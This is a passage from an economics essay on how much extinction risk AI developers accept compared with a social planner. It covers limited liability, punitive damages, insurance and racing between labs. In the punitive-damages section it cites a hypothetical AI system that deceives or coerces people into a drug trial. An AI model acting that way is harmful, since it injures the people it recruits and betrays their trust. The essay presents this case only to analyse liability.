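The right-hand column jumps because halving mortality takes another half a percentage point off the effective discount rate. The rate falls from 0.55 percent without AI to 0.05 percent with it, which makes a constant stream of utility worth eleven times as much. By Ord's break-even rule, the planner then accepts a risk of up to 10/11, or 91 percent.

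Most of the elevenfold gain comes from additional people, because Jones assumes a fixed birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In his second example, a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, so the population settles at twice its former size instead of growing forever. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting then accepts a risk of up to 50 percent.

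Even the 50 percent cutoff assumes room for twice as many people. If land or energy eventually limited the population, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. A planner who counts only the total years of good life would see no gain from longer lifespans, and the cutoff would again fall toward zero as the discount rate fell. So concern for the long-term future supports accepting a large risk only if AI permanently enlarges the population or makes lives better in a way that ordinary growth never would.

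### When faster growth lowers the total risk

All these calculations treat life without AI as safe from extinction, or nearly so. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) instead starts from a world that already has dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons. Halting technological progress in that world would not make it safe, because a constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain.

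Suppose that AI poses a state hazard, meaning one that depends only on the level of technology. The total hazard is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time at every level and so halves the total. Faster progress helps in this way only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed.

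The authors argue that growing wealth could eventually lower existential risk. In their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, A, and a planner decides what share x of it they do consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on it or by forbidding some profitable activities. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant as technology advanced would become safer. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing for safety and the hazard rises. As they get richer, the value of a year of life rises, so the planner devotes a growing share to safety and the hazard falls. The authors call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve in the economics of pollution.

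Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. The hazard eventually changes each year by

−g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1)

In one example, growth is 2 percent, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2, so the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small, but most people who want to slow technology down would expect the chance to fall.

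Step hazard complicates this, because moving faster doesn't reduce the danger that each advance carries. If advances are more dangerous when they come close together, speed can raise the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response can still make faster growth safer, but they partly assume this, because in their model the same safety spending protects against every experiment under way. Monitoring sewage for new pathogens works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, since each laboratory needs its own. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, that rate can also be finite, so growth can be too fast as well as too slow.

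This result concerns technology in general, with safety tools speeding up along with the dangerous ones, so it is not a case for speeding up AI in particular. It also holds only if governments respond to danger roughly as the planner would. The 2024 paper gives an example in which safety policy improves over time rather than with wealth, and faster growth turns a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Laws and treaties may well be closer to that example. Carl Shulman, commenting on an early draft by Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), objected that countries build dangerous technology because of rivalry rather than because they are too poor to care about safety.

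Trammell also has doubts about the link between wealth and safety. In an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, Trammell says that richer societies have usually spent a larger share of their income on medicine, but that new products could reverse this pattern. If AI creates products far more enjoyable than any that exist now, people might reasonably accept more danger to have them sooner.

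### What the benchmark does to the wedge

Suppose a developer would accept a 10 percent risk of extinction. That is 9.7 percentage points more than Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept, and 5.1 points more than Jones's planner would accept at γ = 2. If AI also halves mortality, the same planner would accept a 29 percent risk, which makes the developer too cautious by 19 points.

But the developer's own cutoff depends on the same assumptions. If a chief executive expects AI to double lifespans and the planner doesn't, the resulting difference between their cutoffs reflects a disagreement about medicine, not an externality. A difference in γ isn't an externality either. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the people who make the decision may be unusually willing to gamble, and treat a γ of 1 or less as partly representing them. In their model, lowering γ from 1.5 to 1 raises the cutoff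 from 0.28 percent to 45 percent, even if the decision-maker bears the whole loss. To isolate the externality, an economist has to use the same γ, value of life and medical prospects for both sides, and let only their shares of the gains and losses differ. Whose welfare the planner counts still matters, because it determines which losses are external. If the planner counts only existing people, the loss of future generations doesn't widen the gap between the cutoffs.

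When waiting is an option, a developer can take much more risk than the planner would choose, even if the planner is very tolerant of risk. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 3.4 percent. A developer who launches immediately takes nearly 17 percentage points more risk than that, although existing people would accept a risk of up to 97 percent if the only alternative were never having the technology.

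## How a developer's limited stake changes the risk it accepts

A company that risks human extinction can't lose more than it is worth. A simple model with two outcomes, which doesn't come from a published paper, illustrates how this affects its decisions. A developer worth E must decide whether to launch a dangerous AI system. If the launch goes well, the company's value rises by P. If it goes badly, everyone dies and the company is worth nothing. The developer is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average result in dollars.

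At a risk p, launching brings an average gain of (1 − p) × P and an average loss of p × E. The two are equal when

developer's cutoff risk = P / (P + E)

If the company is worth $1 trillion and success would add $3 trillion, a developer that considers only the company's value would accept up to a 75 percent chance of killing everyone.

A value of $1 trillion is realistic. OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), and Anthropic was reportedly seeking $1.26 to $1.4 trillion in its stock market listing (The Information, *The Anthropic-OpenAI Valuation Gap*). The $3 trillion is a guess, but the risk a company would accept depends only on the ratio of P to E. A company that expected success to double its value would accept a 50 percent risk, and one that expected a 10 percent increase would accept 9 percent.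 A company would be as cautious as Jones's planner at γ = 2 if it expected success to raise its value by only about 5 percent.

Strictly, E is the company's value if it never launched the dangerous system, which may be well below its market value. Investors who buy shares in a $1.25 trillion company are presumably counting on more powerful AI. If half of the $1 trillion in the example depended on the launch, E would be $0.5 trillion, P would be $3.5 trillion, and the cutoff would rise to 87.5 percent.

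### The size of the wedge

The wedge is the developer's cutoff minus the planner's. With the cutoffs from Jones's working paper for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year, it comes to:

| γ | Planner's cutoff | Wedge | Planner's cutoff, mortality halved | Wedge, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 40.0 points | 57.2% | 17.8 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 70.1 points | 29.0% | 46.0 points |
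| 3 | 1.9% | 73.1 points | 26.5% | 48.5 points |

The developer's cutoff is 75 percent in every case because its formula includes neither γ nor the value of a life, so the wedge changes only when the planner's cutoff does. The wedge grows when the planner is more risk-averse, because the planner then gets less out of extra consumption. It also grows when society values lives more highly. Doubling the value of a year of life lowers the planner's cutoff at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 2.6 percent. Health gains narrow the wedge because the planner will accept more risk to get them.

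A developer can also accept less risk than society would. When utility is close to logarithmic, Jones's planner would accept a 93 percent risk in exchange for infinite consumption, while the developer in the example would refuse any risk above 75 percent.

Even a wide wedge between the developer's cutoff and the planner's leads to a bad decision only when the true risk lies between the two. A developer with a cutoff of 75 percent and a planner with a cutoff of 4.9 percent would both launch at a risk of 1 percent and both refuse at 80 percent. At 20 percent, the developer would launch and the planner would refuse.

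The developer and the public would still disagree about precautions when the risk is 1 percent. Removing that risk would be worth $40 billion to the developer, 1 percent of the $4 trillion it would have if it succeeded. At Jones's price of $100,000 per person, removing it would be worth $34 trillion to the roughly 340 million people in the United States, about 850 times as much. So a developer can spend far too little on safety even when it is right to go ahead.

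### Shares of the gains and shares of the losses

In the two-outcome model, the developer bears only a small loss in a catastrophe. That alone doesn't make it accept more risk than a social planner would, because it also receives only part of the gain from a success. Suppose society gains G from a success and loses L in a catastrophe, which has probability p. The planner breaks even when p × L = (1 − p) × G. If we define the odds of catastrophe as its probability divided by the probability of success, the planner accepts odds up to G/L.

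A developer that receives a share a of the gains and bears a share b of the losses breaks even at odds of aG/bL. Therefore

developer's acceptable odds = planner's acceptable odds × (a / b)

If a developer receives a millionth of the gains and bears a millionth of the losses, a/b is 1 and it would make the same choice as the planner, although it has almost nothing at stake compared with the world. If it receives 2 percent of the gains and bears 5 percent of the losses, it is too cautious, and its cutoff is 2 percent when the planner's is 4.9 percent. If it receives 2 percent of the gains and bears 0.2 percent of the losses, its cutoff odds are ten times the planner's, which raises its cutoff to 34 percent.

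Jones's model can supply rough values of a and b for the $1 trillion company. At γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 325 units of utility for each person alive today, and 10 percent growth adds 16.7. At today's consumption, one unit is worth a year's consumption, or $40,000, so G is about $670,000 per person and L is about $13 million. For the United States alone, G totals about $227 trillion and L about $4,400 trillion.

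The developer's $3 trillion prize is then 1.3 percent of the gains, and the $1 trillion it could lose is 0.023 percent of the losses. The first share is about 58 times the second, which raises the cutoff from 4.9 percent to 75 percent. Counting the rest of the world would shrink both shares but leave the ratio roughly the same.

The rule also changes the health results. The wedge at γ = 2 fell to 46 points on the assumption that the company would earn no more from an AI that halved mortality. If it still captured 1.3 percent of the larger gains, its prize would be about $24 trillion and its cutoff 96 percent. The wedge would then be 67 points, nearly as large as before. Health gains narrow the wedge only if the developer can't charge much for them.

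The same rule appears in a two-player model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). Each player tries to be the first to deploy a very powerful AI. The winner takes the whole prize V, and a catastrophe causes each player a loss of D. Tan compares a planner who adds up both players' results with a player who counts its own loss in full and deploys only when its expected profit is positive. That player still deploys too early because it counts a loss of D, while the planner counts 2D.

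If we ignore the cost of the investment, the player accepts odds of catastrophe up to V/D, and the planner accepts odds up to V/(2D). If the prize, V, equals one player's loss, D, the player's cutoff is a 50 percent probability and the planner's is 33 percent. The share rule gives the same answer, since the player receives all of the gains and bears half of the losses. Tan concludes that voluntary safety compliance alone can't close the gap. If the players are companies, the planner would also have to count the losses of everyone outside the race, and the two cutoffs would differ by far more than a factor of two in odds.

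### How much of the benefit developers keep

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimates that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. At least judging by the past, then, Leigh's premise in the Australian Treasury lecture that firms capture much of the gain from a powerful technology looks wrong.

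Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth in the US economy outside farming and estimated that innovators first keep about 7 percent of the savings from a new technology. Nordhaus then assumed that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as patents expire and competitors imitate or improve on the idea. Adding up the later years, with future profits discounted at 10 percent a year, gives the 2.2 percent. Other versions of the calculation give between 1.3 and 3.3 percent. The estimate covers only profits above the normal return on an investment, and it is an average. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the value they create, whereas nobody can keep the value of better weather forecasts.

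By itself, this finding means that companies innovate too little. A developer that keeps 2 percent of the benefits and pays all the costs will turn down many projects that would be good for society. It would also be too cautious about catastrophe if it bore more than 2 percent of the losses. But a developer that loses $1 trillion bears only 0.023 percent of the American losses in Jones's model. If it kept 2.2 percent of the gains, it would earn about $5 trillion and accept a risk of 83 percent. So Leigh's conclusion holds even though innovators have captured little of the upside, because they bear an even smaller share of the downside.

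The developer acts on what it expects to earn, and it may expect far too much. Nordhaus considered the internet companies of the late 1990s, whose market value had risen by nearly $6 trillion. That rise would have made sense if the companies could keep 90 percent of the benefits of their technology. If they could keep 7 percent, the rise should have been about $400 billion. An AI developer that made the same mistake would overestimate P and accept more risk than its true stake justified.

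AI profits may also disappear faster than Nordhaus's 20 percent a year. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 percent in a year, mostly because rivals released newer models. An AI developer's technical lead lasts longer because the developer can carry what it has learned into its next model, but that lead still shrank by about 40 to 50 percent a year.

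The share rule should not use 2 percent for every decision, though, because Nordhaus measures the value of a technology compared with not having it. A company about to release a model may instead be choosing between its own model and a rival's, in which case much of what it earns would otherwise have gone to the rival. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the revenue taken from rivals equals about three quarters of the benefit that buyers get without paying for it.

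Suppose a release earns its developer $5 billion, $3 billion of it taken from rivals, and gives buyers $4 billion in benefits they don't pay for. Society gains 5 − 3 + 4 = $6 billion, and the developer's $5 billion is 83 percent of that. The developer still captures less than the whole gain, which is why Zhang and colleagues conclude that, leaving aside any risk of catastrophe, the race involves too little investment. But its share is far above 2 percent, and it could exceed 100 percent if a slightly better model mainly moved customers from one company to another.

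Jones writes that AI labs' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. That seems right, though the externalities include benefits to others as well as harms. The same company may be too slow to develop a harmless product that mostly benefits its customers and far too quick to launch a dangerous one.

### A founder who would also die

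So far we have counted only the developer's financial gains and losses, but the people who make its decisions would also die in the catastrophe. Jones's formula for the value of life implies that a rich founder would be especially unwilling to gamble, despite standing to gain the most money.

At γ = 2, the value of a year of life, 7c − 1, rises from 6 for an average American to 699 for a founder who consumes 100 times as much, about $4 million a year. The founder already gets 6.99 units of utility a year out of a possible 7, so more money has almost nothing left to add. The highest risk of death that each of them would accept for a permanent tenfold rise in consumption is:

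| γ | Average American | Founder with 100 times the consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 18% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 8% | 0.0008% |

In the richer model, where AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent, the founder's cutoff at γ = 2 is about 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,100. The planner's is 4.9 percent, roughly a hundred times higher. A founder who controlled the company and cared only about personal consumption would therefore be much too cautious from society's point of view. At this γ, a desire for more consumption can't explain why anyone that rich would accept a risk of several percent.

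The calculation relies heavily on the formula at incomes where nobody has tested it. At γ = 2, a year of the founder's life would be worth $2.8 billion. A founder with 40 years left should then be willing to pay $1.1 million to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, which is more than a quarter of a year's consumption and sounds too high. With log utility (γ = 1), the same precaution would be worth about $17,000, which is easier to believe, but the table shows that a founder with log utility might well gamble for money. So the case against greed as an explanation depends on γ staying well above 1 among the very rich.

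The prospect of a longer life could give a founder a stronger reason to gamble than more money does. If the AI also halved mortality, the founder's cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 0.05 percent to 25 percent, close to the planner's 29 percent. Money can't buy the founder many more years today, so the founder values a medical breakthrough about as much as anyone else does. But most other people want longer lives too, so if everyone would get the treatments, this motive adds little or nothing to the wedge between the risk the founder accepts and the risk society would accept.

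### Other reasons to gamble

A founder may also act for shareholders rather than for themselves. Managers who try to raise the share price will behave much like the risk-neutral company, because the share price reflects the company's profits but not the value shareholders place on their own lives.

This is different from doing what shareholders would want. Suppose 100 million Americans own the company through their pension funds. If it succeeded, they would share the $3 trillion and also gain about $67 trillion from faster growth, at the values in Jones's model. In a catastrophe, they would lose the $1 trillion company and $1,300 trillion in the value of their own and later lives. They would accept up to a 5.1 percent chance of catastrophe, barely above the planner's 4.9 percent. A company that counted everything its owners care about would therefore accept little more risk than the planner,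 if enough people owned it.

Shareholders who fear extinction have no good way to express that fear through the stock market. They can sell their shares, but they would still die in the catastrophe. Shares that pay off only if humanity survives can still be a good purchase for someone who thinks it may not. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models this formally. Each investor decides how much AI capacity to pay for and treats the shared danger as given. A planner choosing for society takes into account that all the investors together raise the danger, and so finds a lower return on the same investment. Part of the difference in returns comes from wages and from the AI systems, which divert more of their effort from useful work as capacity grows.

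Power and status may matter more to a founder than consumption does, and Jones's formula puts no ceiling on their value. They wouldn't have to matter very much for a founder to accept a substantial risk. For someone with 40 years to live, a 5 percent risk of immediate death means losing two years of life on average. An ambitious person might plausibly give up two years to be the one who built the most important technology in history. Status also widens the gap between the risk a founder accepts and the risk society would accept, in a way that longer life doesn't. Only one company can be first, so most of the winner's gain in rank is someone else's loss, and the planner would count little of it as a benefit.

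The founder may instead think that the risk is small. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A founder who estimated it at 1 in 10,000 could go ahead without having unusual values. The disagreement would then be about facts, and making the founder bear more of the losses would do little to change the decision.

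In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that people can take this gamble without unusual motives, even if they strongly dislike the idea of extinction. In her example, someone must choose whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call off the project, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this model is the dangerous one. They care a lot about the future of humanity, but less than ten times as much as they care about their own career. A 1 percent chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing a tenth of their career, and they go ahead if calling off the project would hurt them more than that.

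Customers can be in the same position. In Grace's other example, someone can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. They believe systems like this one are slowly taking resources and control away from humanity, and they care about that. But their own purchase would add only slightly to the problem, and they aren't willing to pay thousands of dollars to avoid adding to it.

The argument works best for dangers that are decades away or that many people each contribute to a little. If the catastrophe could come next year, the person in the first example would also be risking their own life, but the private cost of a small contribution would still be small. If an engineer's work raises the probability of extinction by one in a million and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected cost is $10 to the engineer and about $3.4 billion to other Americans. An engineer who thought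 only of themselves would accept that risk for very little pay.

Yet only a little concern for others would reverse the decision. If quitting would cost the engineer $500,000, they should quit if they value a stranger's life at more than about one seven-thousandth of their own. Most people would say they do. Grace's argument therefore relies on people not adding up small harms to hundreds of millions of strangers, which seems to be how people usually behave. Grace points out that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. The engineer may also expect the company to hire a replacement, in which case quitting would reduce the risk by much less than one in a million.

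## Liability law and losses larger than a firm's assets

People who care little about strangers' losses may still take precautions if they have to pay for those losses. Liability law, also called tort law, aims to make people who injure others pay damages equal to the harm. If the neighbors of the coal plant could collect $800 for every ton of soot, the owner would remove ten tons, just as the planner would. Under strict liability, injurers pay for any harm they cause, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they took less than reasonable care.

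Both rules assume that the injurer can pay. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such people behave. In the model, an injurer spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes a loss L. The planner would choose the x that minimizes

x + p(x) × L

An injurer who faces strict liability, cares only about average results and has assets A smaller than L minimizes x + p(x) × A instead. Someone with $30,000 therefore treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000. For a company, the limit comes from limited liability. Victims can take the company's assets but not its shareholders' homes or savings, so shareholders lose at most what they invested.

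### A $3 billion precaution

Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion accident, and a $3 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution saves society 0.5 percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion on average, so it is worth taking. But the company can lose only $100 billion, so the precaution saves the company just $0.5 billion on average, and the company skips it. The company would need $600 billion in assets to break even on the precaution.

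A negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. The precaution then saves the company its whole expected bill, which is 1 percent of its $100 billion in assets, or $1 billion. That is still less than the precaution costs, but a company with $300 billion would now break even.

The company may also start projects that it shouldn't. Even with the precaution, the project costs society $8 billion on average: $3 billion for the precaution and $5 billion in expected harm. Under strict liability, the company skips the precaution and counts only $1 billion of harm, so it goes ahead if the project earns more than $1 billion.

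The negligence rule works only if a court can determine what reasonable care required. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that victims in the United States would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury, and that not building the system doesn't count. Weil therefore wants strict liability for some harms from AI. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this could dramatically raise what potential victims pay to insure themselves, and would leave them worse off if the gain in safety were worth less than the increase.

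### Affordable harm, bankruptcy and extinction

Liability can work well when the company can afford the damages. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but Trout thought it might bankrupt many startups, possibly including OpenAI. OpenAI's reported valuation has since risen from $300 billion to $1.25 trillion, so $20 billion would now be less than 2 percent of its value. A company worth that much would even take the $3 billion precaution, because it could lose the full $1 trillion.

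Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent accidents that cost more than the company is worth. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. Cutting the chance of a $16 trillion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would be worth $80 billion to society but only $6.25 billion to a company worth $1.25 trillion. An essay in Noema magazine describes an AI system that kills a million people and bankrupts its developer. If courts awarded $10 million per death, a $1 trillion company would be bankrupt after 100,000 deaths and would pay nothing for the other 900,000.

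Victims might also collect much less than the company's market value. Much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, its algorithms and the profits that investors expect, and a serious accident could destroy most of that before any court ruled. The prospect of this loss gives the owners some reason to be careful, but liability adds little to that reason because they would lose the value with or without a lawsuit.

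After human extinction, nobody could sue. The cutoff formula for a developer's risk, P/(P + E), already includes the loss of everything the company has, so the prospect of damages can't lower the cutoff. To change the developer's decision, the law has to restrict the company or make it pay beforehand.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting part of the payment early, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil's 2024 explanation of the method, describes a hypothetical AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was aligned, and society was lucky that its failure did so little damage. The court would therefore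 add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. If the system carried a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction, the punitive damages would equal a millionth of the harm from extinction. At $10 million a life, that comes to $3.4 billion for the US population alone.

Each victim's share would be

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, here $3.4 billion. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total harm that the developer could expect to pay for in ordinary damages. E_P is an elasticity that measures how much the precautions against this injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the risk of the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. E_A is the average elasticity over all the injuries. If C_T is $100 million, a patient who lost $1 million would receive $34 million for an injury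 with average elasticity, and $68 million for one with twice the average. Without the weighting by elasticity, a developer could save money by preventing embarrassing small accidents while leaving the larger danger in place.

Weil defines C_T as expected harm but suggests that courts could measure the harm that has happened, which can be very different. If only one in ten such releases leads to an accident that victims can sue over, the developer pays only one time in ten. For its expected payment to equal N, the award must be ten times N, or $34 billion. Courts would reach that award by using expected harm for C_T, but using actual harm would leave the developer paying a tenth of what it should.

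The judgment-proof problem also returns when the risk of extinction is large. At $10 million each, the lives of everyone in the United States are worth $3,400 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could therefore pay for at most a 1 in 3,400 chance of killing them all, even if a smaller accident were certain to come first. The award would be $170 trillion for a 5 percent risk and $34 trillion for a 1 percent risk. Either would bankrupt the company, so it would have a strong reason to avoid small accidents but no reason to reduce the extinction risk from 5 percent to 1 percent.

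Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four other objections. Using punitive damages this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Smaller accidents that share causes with the catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of the connection would vary widely, giving developers such a noisy signal that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. Weil acknowledges that US courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that didn't happen, and therefore thinks legislatures are more likely to make the change. Weil also concedes that the method fails if developers expect few warning accidents.

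### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

A government could instead require developers to buy liability insurance. They wouldn't buy enough by choice, because a company with $100 billion that bought $1 trillion of coverage would spend nine-tenths of the premium insuring losses it could never pay itself. If the law forced it to buy full coverage at a fair price, its premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so it would spend $3 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion.

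For liability insurance to encourage care, the insurer has to be able to check what the company does. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the company is, a fully insured company gains nothing from being careful. It may even take less care than it would without insurance, when its own assets would be at risk. Shavell expects insurers to be good at checking equipment they can inspect and bad at checking behavior, such as how thoroughly a nuclear plant trains its operators. Much AI safety work is probably more like operator training than equipment, so insurers may find it hard to check.

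The insurance industry is also too small. Trout finds that no company's total coverage exceeds about $20 billion, and that all US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the company these amounts:

| Legal requirement | Saving from the $3 billion precaution | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|
| None, with $100 billion in assets | $0.5 billion | No |
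| $20 billion of insurance, priced by risk | $0.6 billion | No |
| $1 trillion of insurance, one price for all | Nothing | No |
| $1 trillion of insurance, priced by risk | $5 billion | Yes |
| $600 billion in assets | $3 billion | Breaks even |

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favors compulsory insurance, mainly because an insurer could inspect developers and pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs engineers, inspects the plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Trout wants one specialized insurer to cover a few large developers without excluding catastrophes. The proposal would also bar developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Compulsory insurance could reduce the risk of extinction if the precautions that prevent a $20 billion accident also help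 prevent a much worse one. That seems plausible for security failures but less so for a system that behaves well until it is very capable.

Insurance would also be difficult to price. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price known dangers, such as nuclear accidents, fairly well, but that they did not anticipate the attacks of September 11, 2001. For risks that no private insurer can cover, Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts. This fee would in effect be a tax collected before any harm occurs.

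A minimum capital requirement is simpler because nobody has to price the risk. The government sets how much in assets a company must hold before it can do the dangerous work. In the example, $600 billion would be just enough. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could easily pay for the expected harm ($5 billion with the precaution in the example) but don't own hundreds of billions. In AI, only a few very large companies could meet the requirement. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash.

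### Owners, rivals and safety rules

Courts can sometimes make shareholders pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Extending liability to owners helps if they have money and can control the company. A founder or a large corporate investor may meet both conditions, but a pension saver with a few shares can't supervise an AI laboratory. Even the richest owners' fortunes are small next to a $16 trillion loss.

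A proposal described on Oxford Law Blogs would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them can't pay, giving them a reason to monitor each other. Weil, replying to a similar suggestion, estimates that sharing liability would increase the amount victims could collect by less than a factor of ten. Four companies worth $1 trillion each could together cover a quarter of a $16 trillion loss. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI also points out that there is no practical way to make a developer liable for prompting its rivals to rush.

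Safety rules set in advance don't depend on anyone's assets. The government could order the company to take the $3 billion precaution, and such an order would work just as well against a risk of extinction. But the regulator would have to know which precautions are worth taking, and AI developers usually know more about this than the regulator. Shavell adds that rules don't stop companies from doing too much of a dangerous activity. After paying for the precaution, the company still counts only $0.5 billion of the remaining $5 billion in expected harm. It would go ahead with any project that earned more than $3.5 billion, even though the precaution and expected harm together cost society $8 billion.

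*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues against treating liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives, because liability directly targets the harm that developers impose on others. The argument is good when companies can pay for the damage they cause. But liability can address extinction risk only if smaller accidents provide a warning first or developers pay in advance, while regulation requires neither condition.

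### Liability law and insurance in 2026

In the fall of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several changes to AI liability. Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Easier lawsuits would make developers account for more of the harm they could pay for, but developers still couldn't pay more than their assets. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal penalties can deter people when the loss of a company's assets doesn't, because a prison sentence takes as many years from a rich executive as from anyone else.

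Other senators have discussed rules that would apply before any harm occurs. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a possible "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

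US insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Three standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026, and the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and two other large insurers had filed to use these exclusions or their own versions, and by mid-year a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states (Rosanes 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Some British insurers, by contrast, now state expressly that they cover AI (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

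The new exclusions mostly affect everyday claims against businesses that use AI. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout finds that existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. In Shavell's model, losing coverage can make a company more careful because it has more of its own money at stake. But the company also no longer has an insurer with a reason to inspect its precautions, and less money is available to compensate victims.

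## How rivalry between developers adds to the risk they take

A developer that slows down for safety may lose its market to a rival that keeps going. The two-outcome model of a $1 trillion company left this out, because the company's prize did not depend on how fast its rivals moved. When the prize depends on who moves fastest, developers may accept more risk than they would if they decided together.

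### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The higher µ is, the more capability matters relative to skimping on safety.

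A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, the only downside of safety is that a team may fall behind its rivals. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety, as would a planner in charge of all the teams, so rivalry causes all of the risk.

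Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing to a rival, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and if it wins, its AI is ε more likely to fail, so its expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). With µ and e both at 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. If e falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

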